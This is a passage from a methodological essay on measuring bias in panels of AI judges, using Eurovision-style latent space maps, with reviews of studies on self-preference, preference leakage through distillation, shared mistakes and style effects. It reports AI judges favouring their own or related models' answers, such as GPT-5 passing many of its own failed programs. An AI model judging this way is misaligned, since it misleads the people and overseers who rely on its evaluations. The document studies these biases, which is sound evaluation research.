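This measures how much more Ash leans toward Birch than Elm does, but it doesn't show which of the two judges leans. A preference for Birch's style that both judges share still counts as merit. Each verdict is only a win or a loss, so estimating the log-odds takes verdicts on many prompts.

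Affinity may also differ between kinds of prompt. Two models might agree closely about code but hardly at all about poetry. *Latent space models for grouped multiplex networks* (Kagan, MacDonald and colleagues, 2025) divides each participant's position into coordinates shared by all rounds, shared within a group of rounds, or specific to one round. For AI judges, the groups could be coding, medicine and creative writing. Separating these parts requires at least two groups with at least two rounds in each. The proof also assumes the coordinates are linearly independent, which requires at least ten participants if every part has two dimensions (author's own calculation). These conditions are sufficient, so smaller panels may also work, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. The method also treats ties as mutual, so analysts would first have to average each pair of models' ratings of each other.

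### Developers as countries, generations as contests

The setup matches Eurovision more closely if the participants are developers and the rounds are generations of their models. Developers enter a new model in each generation, as countries enter a new song each year. Merit can rise or fall from one generation to the next, while a developer's data, training methods and house style partly persist. As in the model that D'Angelo and colleagues fitted to the Eurovision votes, the pairwise equation then needs a weight β(k) on the distances, where k is now the generation. The same likelihood can leave out developers that skipped a generation, as it left out absent countries. Within each generation, the prompts make the individual ratings more precise.

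With this design, an analyst who still has an old model can have it grade new answers, whereas a song contest cannot have the public of 1998 vote on the songs of 2015. Having old and new judges each grade both old and new candidates would show whether a change in affinity came from the judge or from the work.

One difficulty is that few developers have released many comparable generations, and in the artificial tests by D'Angelo and colleagues the recovered maps were less reliable with only three rounds. Another is that a developer's position on the map can change, for example if it starts training on another developer's outputs. Sewell and Chen let each student's position take a random step from week to week and estimate the size of the steps, and the same method would suit developers.

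### A judge's own answers

AI panels often collect self-ratings, which Eurovision does not allow. A judge is at distance zero from itself, so a distance map already predicts that its affinity will be strongest for its own work. Self-preference may be only this affinity, which the judge would show to any work equally close to its taste. Or the judge may give its own work extra support beyond what distance predicts, which the self term s_j represents.

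After removing leniency, compare judge j's score for its own answer with the score that judge i gives the same answer. Merit cancels, and the gap is

d_ij + s_j

The gap between a model's score for its own answer and an outside judge's score for it shrinks as the judge gets closer to the model. It shrinks to zero if self-preference is only affinity at distance zero, and to s_j if there is a separate self term, s_j. For example, if outside judges at distances of 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 score an answer 0.4, 1.0 and 2.0 points below its author's own score, s_j is zero. If they score it 0.9, 1.5 and 2.5 points below, s_j is 0.5.

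The distances must come from the models' ratings of one another, without the self-ratings, or the test is circular. Even then, adding 0.5 to every distance between different models and to the overall average leaves all their ratings of one another unchanged, and turns the second case into the first, with no self term. Only the geometry of the map prevents this, because most sets of points on a plane cannot be rearranged so that every distance grows by the same amount. Pavone, Durante and Ryder (2025), in *Phylogenetic Latent Space Models for Network Data*, prove that this constraint is enough to determine the distances when the number of participants exceeds 2K + 1, where K is the number of dimensions. A flat map therefore needs at least six participants. Their proof covers a model without leniency or merit, and those terms make the problem harder.

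The estimated self term also depends on how support falls with distance. If the map uses squared distances, support barely falls near each judge, so the map predicts that a close relative of an answer's author will rate the answer almost as highly as the author does. Plain distances predict a steeper fall, so the same ratings could produce a large self term with squared distances and a small one with plain distances.

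Adding a judge's close relatives to the panel would make the test less dependent on the choice of map. The panel could include the judge, a lightly retrained version of it, an earlier release and a more distant sibling, all rating one another's answers. If the lightly retrained version rates the judge's answers as generously as the judge does, a self term would explain little. Each model should also answer each prompt several times, so that a judge's liking for one particular answer isn't mistaken for a liking for the model. Ansari and colleagues lacked such data, so their family result cannot separate the two preferences.

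The self term should vary between judges. In the story-ingredient study by Chae and colleagues, the standard deviation of the self effect across the ten judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. A sensible model would draw each s_j from a common distribution and estimate that distribution's mean and spread.

Margalit and colleagues are more cautious. They collect self-ratings but leave them out of the ranking, and report the gap between a model's scores for itself and its peers' scores for it only as a description. They note that recognition of its own work, preference for its own style and differences in severity between raters could all contribute to the gap. Leaving out self-ratings protects the ranking from self-preference, but not from affinity between sibling models.

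### What a small panel can support

A flat map can describe a panel only if the ratings contain enough independent information about affinity. This information is easy to count for a panel without self-ratings (author's own calculation).

Among n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has an average affinity across its two directions of rating. Once leniency and merit are removed, each model's average affinities must sum to zero, and these n constraints leave n(n − 3)/2 free values. The map has 2n coordinates, but shifting it along either axis or rotating it doesn't change the distances between models, so it uses 2n − 3 parameters.

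| Participants | Mutual affinity contrasts | Parameters of a flat map | One-way contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 13 | 21 |
| 12 | 54 | 21 | 55 |
| 49 (Eurovision) | 1,127 | 95 | 1,128 |

The last column counts the independent ways in which one model can favour another more than the other favours it. A distance map cannot use these contrasts, but they are a useful check on it, since large one-way affinities would mean it is the wrong model.

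With four participants, many maps fit the same ratings equally well. With six, the map has as many parameters as there are contrasts, so a good fit is no evidence that the map is right. With eight, seven contrasts are left over to test the map, but self terms, sharpness and family terms must be estimated from the same data. More prompts make each cell of the table more precise but do not add cells, so the 9,312 judgments that Awuni and colleagues collected describe only four families. Their panel does include ratings within each family, which raises the number of mutual contrasts from two to six. However, a flat map could use those ratings only by placing each family's judge and its candidate at the same point, which assumes family preference instead of testing it.

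Having more contrasts than parameters doesn't guarantee a unique map. The uniqueness proof by Tian and colleagues for maps with participant effects requires more than eight participants. The 12-model panel of Margalit and colleagues would be a good first test. It has 54 mutual contrasts for 21 parameters and includes two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its raw scores are available. However, each model gave only one answer per question, so the panel would be better for testing the map than for isolating self terms.

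### Using known relatives

In a small panel, outside knowledge of which models are related can replace some of the missing data. The simplest way to use it is to add a single term f whenever a judge and a candidate come from the same family. This needs only one parameter, works with four families and may be all that a small panel can support. But it treats all pairs within a family as equally close and all other pairs as equally unrelated, apart from what the map adds.

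A less rigid way is to change the prior for the positions so that each family has its own centre and its models are placed around that, rather than independently around the centre of the map. Ratings can still move a model away from its family if they are numerous and clear, but if they are sparse, the model stays near its relatives. Because this prior assumes that relatives are likely to be close, it cannot also be evidence that they favour one another. To test for that, an analyst would have to compare predictions for held-out ratings with and without the prior.

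Pavone and colleagues extend this idea to families within families by placing the participants at the tips of a tree. All positions start together at the root and wander at random along the branches. Two participants wander together until their branches part, and independently afterwards. If the tree has height 1 and two participants part at height t, their coordinates have a correlation of t. On a flat map with variance σ² in each dimension, their expected squared distance is

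4σ²(1 − t)

Two language models that diverge at 0.9 have an expected squared distance of 0.4σ², compared with 4σ² for two that diverge at the root. The ordinary latent space model is the special case in which all the language models diverge at the root.

The method learns the tree from the network itself. When there are several networks, each has its own positions, but all of them share one tree. Pavone and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true tree as the number of networks grows. In their simulations with 20 to 80 participants, the estimate became steadily more certain as the number of networks rose from one to 80. The method therefore suits a panel whose affinities vary by prompt while its family structure stays the same. But the model is designed for undirected ties that are either present or absent, so it would need terms for merit and for ratings that differ by direction.

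Pavone and colleagues warn against reading the tree as a record of evolution. The warning would matter more for AI models, because a reader could easily mistake the tree for a history of their training. The tree would group models that give similar ratings, so two unrelated models could share a branch. They also describe a 2026 statistical model by Pu and colleagues that takes a known tree as given, which would let an analyst enter documented lineage directly. But a branching tree allows each model only one parent, so it cannot fully represent the lineage of a model built on one developer's base model and trained on the outputs of another's.

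### The nearest existing methods

The closest method already in use for judge panels comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*. They give each judge a consensus score for every candidate, multiplied by the judge's sharpness, and add a product term for structured disagreement:

logit = g_j(b_c − b_e) + u_j'(v_c − v_e)

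The product is the same kind that Hoff uses for trade between countries, so one model can favor another without being favored in return. It also needs more data than a map. With the same eight models as judges and candidates, two dimensions of disagreement use 22 parameters and sharpness uses another 7, out of 41 contrasts without self-ratings (author's calculation).

Yu and colleagues show why the disagreement matters with an example in which three judges rank three answers to a coding task. One answer is correct but terse, another is polished but has a fatal bug, and the third is incomplete. A coding expert ranks the correct answer first, while two general judges rank the polished one first. Pooling the judges' rankings gives the correct answer only a 31% chance of beating the polished one, and more comparisons only make that wrong conclusion more certain. The fitted model still places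 the polished answer first in the consensus, but it shows that the expert disagrees.

On four real collections of comparisons, the model predicted 62% to 76% of held-out verdicts, while a version with sharpness alone predicted 58% to 70%. The gain was six to eight points on three collections and one point on the fourth. Yu and colleagues also injected a source that always favoured a fixed group of candidates and supplied about as many comparisons as all the other judges combined. The rank correlation with the original ranking fell to between 0.17 and 0.62 on three collections and to −0.33, a partial reversal, on the fourth. The model did better than simpler ones on those three, but a correlation of 0.17 preserves little of a ranking.

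The model is identifiable only if disagreement is constrained to be unrelated to the consensus scores. Any affinity that correlates with merit therefore counts as sharpness. If the strongest candidate favours itself, part of that preference will make it look like a sharper judge. Yu and colleagues treat signs of self-preference and family preference in their results as hypotheses to check, which seems right given this constraint.

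Another approach, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), looks for common causes behind the judges' scores without using the candidates' identities. It starts from a table with one row per answer and one column per judge, and separates direct links between particular judges from a few hidden factors that affect many judges, such as quality or a preference for longer answers. A matrix of how judges' scores vary together may not be enough to separate these factors from one another. For some kinds of data, comparing three independent groups of judges at once, with a three-way table called a tensor, makes this possible.

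Zhao and colleagues still need a way to tell which factor is quality. By default, they assume it is the strongest factor the judges share, and where that is doubtful they suggest using a small set of human ratings. Across 12 benchmarks, their method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges. The method doesn't record which model wrote each answer, so it cannot estimate one model's affinity for another.

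The nearest published distance map of language models is in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It places 1,348 models and 5,761 test questions together, so that a model is more likely to answer a nearby question correctly. The equation has an overall effect for each model, an overall effect for each question, and the distance between them. This is the same structure as merit, leniency and distance, except that models are paired with questions instead of with one another, so the table has no diagonal.

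On the map, questions from a task about following directions formed two separate groups, one containing all 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and the other all 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Across four benchmarks, grouping by correct answer was stronger when Luo and colleagues scored option labels such as A and B than when they scored the text of the options. The map therefore partly reflected how the models responded to the format of the test. A map of AI judges could likewise reflect how they respond to answer order or the scoring scale, and two judges might appear close because both favour the first answer or avoid the top score. Repeating the ratings in both orders and on more than one scale would show which distances persist.

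## What makes one model close to another

Two models that are close together on a map of judges rate each other's work higher than leniency and merit predict, but the map doesn't show why. The models may find each other's wording familiar, one may have been trained on the other's answers, or both may make the same mistakes.

For countries, D'Angelo and colleagues tested possible reasons by adding measured facts about each pair, such as a shared border, to the model alongside the distances. For language models, the pairwise equation would gain the term

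θ(x_jc − x_je)

where x_jc is a measured feature of judge j and candidate c, such as how similar their writing is, and θ is its weight. A θ clearly above zero means that the feature goes with support that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. If the distances or the family term f shrink when the feature comes in, the feature overlaps with whatever they were measuring. In the Eurovision data the overlap was small, since adding all five facts about each pair left the map almost unchanged.

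A panel of eight models can support only a few features that have one value per pair of models, because a two-dimensional map leaves only seven contrasts for estimating their effects. There is far more data for estimating the effects of features that vary from answer to answer.

### Text that a judge finds likely

One such feature is perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Models usually assign low perplexity to their own text, so a judge that rates predictable text highly will also rate its own text highly.

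Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed this explanation in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two models, and tested eight of the models as judges. GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference. It agreed with the voters on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. The gap may overstate the bias, because the voters preferred GPT-4's answer in about 88% of these pairs (author's own calculation). If some of the votes against GPT-4 were careless, a fair judge would also have disagreed with votes against it more often than with votes for it.

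Wataoka and colleagues could compute perplexities for six judges, and for these they grouped the pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, those four treated their own answers much like other answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference is really a preference for familiar text.

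The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Perplexities were unavailable for GPT-4, the judge with the most self-preference. Of the six judges that could be tested, only Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B had shown much self-preference.

Newer tests suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, it statistically accounted for 61% of the family coefficient. *Fairness or Fluency?* tested M-Prometheus-14B as a judge choosing between answers in English and Chinese. The model's preferences correlated with the difference in log perplexity at only −0.3 to −0.4, and it remained biased toward English when that difference was held fixed.

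Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity is not a substantial cause. In their story-ingredient experiment, each judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet no average self-preference remained after the controls. But familiarity had less chance to affect the results with a fixed list of sentences than it would with free writing. The effect of their labels is harder to explain by familiarity alone, because the text stayed the same.

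### Training on another model's answers

Many developers train models on text that another model wrote, which is called distillation when a smaller "student" learns from a stronger "teacher". Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its own students in *Preference Leakage* (2025).

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. They did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. Both students started as raw pre-trained models, to avoid traces of earlier teachers. Each teacher then judged pairs of students on two public sets of questions. On one set, the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini received these shares of the wins:

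| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Double-centring this table leaves 9.15 points of affinity in every cell, positive for a judge's own student and negative for the other. Li and colleagues divide the 9.15 by each student's average share of wins, which gives 19.9% and 16.9%, and report the mean, 18.4%, as the preference leakage score. Averaged over both sets of questions, the scores were:

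| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A score near zero for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that the two models are close together, not that they are neutral judges. If each student sits at its teacher's position on a map, the score reflects the distance between the two teachers, and a GPT-4o close to Llama will favour Llama's student about as much as its own. The results would fit a map with GPT-4o and Llama close together and Gemini far from both. They would also fit if only Gemini favoured its students, because a table with two judges and two candidates can't show which judge is biased. Human labels for 100 questions give some support to the second explanation, since measured against them, Gemini favoured its students most and Llama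 least.

Li and colleagues chose the teachers, so their result is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation in an existing panel. The students they compared started from the same model and trained on answers to the same prompts, so the differences between them came from the teachers' answers.

The researchers then varied how the judge was related to the teacher, using the Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini lines:

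| Relation of judge to teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's answers, and reused the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Teacher had trained on the judge's answers, and used new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same developer, same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, the judge's student taught a student of its own, and the judge favored this "grandchild" almost as much as its own student. Sharing only a developer had a much smaller effect. Part of that difference may come from the judges' ability, since the different-series judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and less capable judges show weaker preferences of any kind.

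Leakage also rose with the teacher's share of the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. When the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students trained on those choices, the leakage score fell to 5.2%. Training on a teacher's text therefore seems to pass on more of the preference than training on its choices.

The judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers. Given two answers, they were right between 30% and 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. So the answers carry a clear trace of the teacher, which a judge can favour without being able to identify.

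Existing models offer weaker evidence because no experimenter assigned their training. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text. When four models built on Qwen judged one another, 9 of the 12 combinations of judge and judged model showed a positive preference, but 12 coin tosses would give at least 9 heads about 7% of the time (author's own calculation). LLaVA-1.5 also tended to favour successors that had inherited much of its training pipeline.

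### Making the same mistakes

Two models with no known connection can still behave alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

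Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3%, so they would agree on about 65.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. The full measure uses the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice.

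Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. They calculated similarity from a multiple-choice version of the same questions. The share of a model's answers that a judge accepted correlated with the model's similarity to that judge, at 0.84 on average. Much of this correlation reflects ability, because good models resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and still significant for all nine judges.

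In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to Qwen 2.5 7B's 41%.

Shared mistakes could produce this affinity even if judges had no preference for a particular style. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

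Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, which would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable. Their control for accuracy is also imperfect because it comes from the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked written answers. The measured effect of similarity may therefore partly reflect real differences in merit.

### Style and shared belief

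Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the style of answers directly. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The main test used pairs in which the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, so choosing its own was always an error.

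A separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges then chose the rival's correct answer more often. Among four further judges, accuracy rose by 3.1 to 6.7 percentage points. Lower quality doesn't seem to be the reason, because the same swaps had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, and people who compared 500 answers before and after the swap found no difference in quality.

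Synonym swaps reduced self-preference, so Mahbub and Feng tried a stronger disguise. They had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, which put both answers in the judge's style, but self-preference went up. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once there was no difference in style. However, their quality checks focused on the synonym swaps, so the paraphrasing may also have weakened some of the rival's arguments.

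They also swapped the reasoning, attaching the judge's own to the rival's option and the rival's to the judge's option. The three larger models became more likely to choose the correct option, which they had originally rejected, when it came with their own reasoning, so style can outweigh a judge's belief about the answer.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the effect of the synonyms to self-recognition. Results from the four further judges give this only mixed support. Mistral Small recognised its own answers 8.3% of the time before the swap and 7.1% after, yet its accuracy improved the most. Like the students in the leakage experiment, a judge seems able to respond to familiar style without identifying the author. The bias does not require names either, since revealing them slightly reduced it in the clinical study by Ansari and colleagues.

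Li and colleagues had a third model rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of cue at a time, and no single change removed the preference. For the GPT and Gemini pair, removing the original style cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the formatting cut it to 9.8%, and removing the original wording cut it to 11.2%. For Llama and Gemini, removing either the style or the formatting cut leakage from 18.8% to about 14.5%, while removing the wording hardly changed it.

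### Yes-or-no criteria

Style should matter less when a judge only has to decide whether an answer meets a specific requirement. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with 12 models that both wrote and judged answers. In two of their three benchmarks, a program can check every requirement, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test.

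The study looked only at requirements that an answer failed and counted how often the judge wrongly passed them. It then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the coding benchmark, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failures but only 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. For failures by its relative GPT-oss-120B, the ratio was about 12. Eleven of the 12 judges had a family ratio above 1, though most were below 2.

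A strong model's failures may be harder to spot, which could raise the ratio without any self-preference. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5's code with Claude 4.5 Sonnet's on the 209 tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 5.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 12.8.

Ratios on the instruction-following benchmark were mostly just above 1, and few were statistically significant. Some judges had little room to show a preference there. The three Gemma judges, for example, already passed 86% to 96% of the failures by unrelated models.

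A likely reason for the large ratios in coding is that the judges could not run the code. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking it, and so may related models. If so, narrow criteria would help only when the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, where family preference was small, the judges had a written record of each planted error.

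Pombal and colleagues also tested two of the explanations above on the nine judges with open weights. The self-preference ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that each judge found most predictable, so predictability did not remove it. The ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they did not. Causation could run in either direction, since a judge may attribute a program to itself because the program looks correct.

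### Why a smaller coefficient doesn't prove a cause

Suppose Ash judges 100 answers by Birch, a related model, and 100 by Cedar, an unrelated one. Ash gives one extra point to every answer it agrees with, and nothing else affects its marks. It agrees with 80 of Birch's answers and 20 of Cedar's, so the family coefficient is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

Now add predictability. Ash finds 90% of the answers it agrees with predictable, and 10% of the others.

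| | Predictable answers | Average extra | Unpredictable answers | Average extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 74 | 0.97 | 26 | 0.31 |
| Cedar | 26 | 0.69 | 74 | 0.03 |
| Difference | | 0.28 | | 0.28 |

Among equally predictable answers, Birch's lead is only 0.28. Adding predictability to the regression therefore cuts the family coefficient by 53%, and predictability itself gets a large coefficient of 0.67. But rewriting an answer to make it more predictable would not change any of its marks. The coefficient is large because predictability is correlated with agreement, which the regression omits.

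The numbers would be the same if the extra point went to answers that were better in a way only Ash could detect. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their result. A similar doubt arose in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The benchmark's designers could not tell whether this was a family effect or a real disagreement about quality.

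Predictability might instead be a real cause of higher marks and itself result from lineage. Birch might have trained on Ash's answers, which made its text more predictable to Ash and so raised the marks Ash gave it. Controlling for predictability would then remove part of lineage's effect, so even a family coefficient of zero would not show that lineage was irrelevant.

Comparing answers within a pair rules out some of these explanations. Birch has the same relation to Ash on every prompt, so lineage alone can't explain why Ash rates Birch's more predictable answers above its less predictable ones. Subtracting other judges' marks for the same answers removes any merit that all the judges detect equally. Ash's higher ratings could still come from agreement with the answers or from quality that the other judges miss.

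Experiments that change the feature directly are more convincing, but one change can have several effects. Mahbub and Feng chose synonym swaps because small edits to a model's own text can greatly change the probability that model assigns to it. So the swaps may have worked by making the text less predictable, disguising its author, or both.

### What a developer's name leaves out

Lineage is the hardest feature to measure, because most developers don't disclose their training data. A model may also be trained on a competitor's outputs. Vicuna, for example, is Meta's Llama fine-tuned on outputs from OpenAI's models. A family term based on the original developer would treat Vicuna as unrelated to a GPT-4 judge.

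Judges that share a family name with the models they rate can also behave differently, depending on the family and the task. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in Claude and GPT judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Pombal and colleagues found that Claude judges had family ratios of 1.6 to 1.7 in coding but about 0.9 on medical conversations, where the reference was a majority vote of judges. They say it is an open question how to define and measure relatedness.

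Researchers have begun to infer lineage from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs which model descends from which by comparing the probabilities that models assign to given texts, but many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. *LLM DNA* (2025) proposes a compact summary of a model's behaviour that should stay intact when the model changes slightly. PhyloLM, an earlier method, needs only outputs, and compares the first four characters of models' continuations of a set of prompts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared PhyloLM with a newer measure on 30 models and found that the two measures ranked pairs of models differently, so the choice of measure affects which models look related.

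A map estimated from ratings would add a measure of closeness that applies directly to judging and needs no disclosure from developers. It would be most useful when it places two models closer together than we would expect from knowing who developed them. If an output-based method also finds the two similar, a hidden training link becomes more plausible, though not certain. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reason independently, because they saw the same benchmark data or because they inherited the same habits. The distance between two models also can't show which one learned from the other.

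To help calibrate the map, an analyst could train copies of one base model, each on a different panel member's answers, then add the copies to the panel and measure how far each moves toward its teacher. This would show how much closeness a known amount of training produces, and so how much training it would take to explain the closeness of a suspicious pair.

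## Shared preferences that pass for merit

A map of judges shows only the preferences on which they differ. If every judge on a panel overrates the same irrelevant feature, such as length, the judges move no closer together on the map, but candidates with that feature look better.

To see why, split the merit term into the real quality of candidate c's work, q_c, and a taste for that work that all the judges share, t_c:

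P(j,c) = μ + a_j + q_c + t_c + γ_jc

Adding any number h_c to each q_c and subtracting it from the matching t_c leaves every sum q_c + t_c the same, so no rating changes.

The ratings determine only this sum, and the fitted model reports it as merit, however many rounds there are.

### Tastes that judges have in common

AI judges seem to share some tastes of this kind. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five AI judges with two human readers on 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. The human readers chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The gap is only a rough estimate, since it comes from two readers and 30 pairs, but a panel of those four judges would count formatting as merit.

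Judges may also share a taste for text written by language models. In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), models of several families preferred model-written summaries to human ones, even when another model had written the summary. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined which models chose which models' text in earlier experiments on "AI–AI bias" and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. But the taste isn't universal, since *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found no general bias toward AI-rewritten documents with one particular pair of judge and rewriter. A taste that raised all language models equally would not change their ranking among themselves, but it would put a human contestant at a disadvantage.

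A panel of AI judges can pass a test for family preference and still disagree with people. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), AI judges and people rated answers to health questions in three Indian languages. Judges' ratings of their own family's answers were within 0.035 standard deviations of the other judges' ratings. Yet when the judges chose between two answers, their agreement beyond chance was 0.445 with one another and only 0.128 with people. A column contrast would not have revealed this gap. The gap may not all be bias, since the human raters may have missed medical errors that the judges noticed.

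### When the panel changes, merit changes

In a latent model, the judges don't all need to have the same taste for this to happen. Take the product model that Hoff uses for trade, in which judge j's affinity for candidate c is u_j'v_c, and let ū be the average of the judges' u. Then

u_j'v_c = (u_j − ū)'v_c + ū'v_c

The last term is the same for every judge, so the model adds it to the candidate's merit. A candidate gains merit by having qualities that the average judge on this panel likes, and a different panel would have a different ū. Merit here means average appeal, which is one of the two meanings it can have in a map.

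How a model divides ratings between merit and average taste depends on where the map's origin is placed, which is a convention. Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Statistical Inference on Latent Space Models for Network Data* that, for undirected networks, estimating the predicted ties doesn't require this convention. A model can therefore predict ratings well however it divides them between merit and taste.

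For example, suppose eight equally good and equally strict models judge one another and themselves. Five belong to one family, and each of the five adds 0.4 to the mark it gives every family member, including itself. Each family member's average mark then rises by 5 × 0.4 / 8 = 0.25, while the three outsiders' averages stay the same. The family therefore appears to lead by 0.25 in merit, although all eight models are equally good.

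The five judges' own averages also rise by 0.25, so they look lenient. Double-centring leaves these affinities (author's own calculation):

| | Family's answers | Outsiders' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Family's judges | +0.06 | −0.09 |
| Outside judges | −0.09 | +0.16 |

The outsiders now look like the more partial group, although they have favoured nobody. Recovering the original 0.4 requires combining all four cells: 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.40. An analyst who looked for blocs by finding the largest affinities would identify the wrong models.

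With only one judge from the family on a panel of eight, the false lead would be 0.05. With two judges from each of four families, all favouring their own by 0.4, every candidate would gain 0.1, so the ranking would be correct. Balance works less well if some families favour their own more than others do. When Awuni and colleagues removed one family from their balanced panel, between 2.2% and 13.4% of pairwise outcomes changed, depending on the family. Using only Qwen judges changed 22.1%.

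### Correcting a bias by assumption

If the suspect feature is known, an analyst can try to remove its effect by adding it to the Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that comparisons alone cannot support this correction. In the notation used here, their model for a single judge is

logit P(judge picks c over e) = (b_c − b_e) + w(x_c − x_e) + π

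The feature x_c might be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, w is how much the judge rewards elaboration, and π is the position effect. For any number δ, adding δx_c to every merit and subtracting δ from w leaves all the probabilities the same. This is the earlier proof with h_c = δx_c. The position effect does not have this problem because each pair of answers appears in both orders.

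Xu and colleagues confirmed the result on 48 pools of answers, using verdicts from four judges. In each pool they fixed w at a series of values within one logit of the estimate and refitted everything else. The log-likelihood of the fits differed by 0.0000 nats in every pool. Although the largest pools had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest, they contained no more information about w.

Software still returns an estimate, because the usual method adds a prior. With φ_c for a candidate's apparent quality, b_c + wx_c, the estimate is

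w = λN Cov(φ, x) / (λN Var(x) + 1/τ²)

Here N is the number of answers, and λ and τ set the strength of the priors on merit and on w. The prior treats real quality as unrelated to the feature, so the formula counts the covariance between the feature and apparent quality as bias. The main experiment has 30 answers, half of them elaborate, with λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1. With these values, the formula attributes about 99% of the average difference between elaborate and terse answers to bias (author's own calculation).

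The correction is appropriate when elaboration is worthless. In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues built answers about the Moon from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to half of the answers, regardless of how many of their statements were true. Fifteen judges compared the answers, and the researchers measured the share of the five best answers that each judge found. The correction raised this share by 0.20 to 0.32 for five cheap judges that favoured elaboration, though only two of them had enough pools for an individually significant result. Most of the stronger judges found all five answers without the correction.

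In other data, the feature was a sign of quality, or the judge barely rewarded it, and the correction did harm:

| Answers and judge | Role of length or elaboration | Best answers found, plain model | Best answers found, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon answers, Llama 3.1 8B | Worthless, but the judge rewards it | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Moon answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Worthless, and the judge mildly dislikes it | 0.93 | 0.87 |
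| SummEval, a set of news summaries | People rate longer summaries higher | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, a set of chatbot answers | The reference ranking, by GPT-4, rewards detail | 0.58 | 0.52 |

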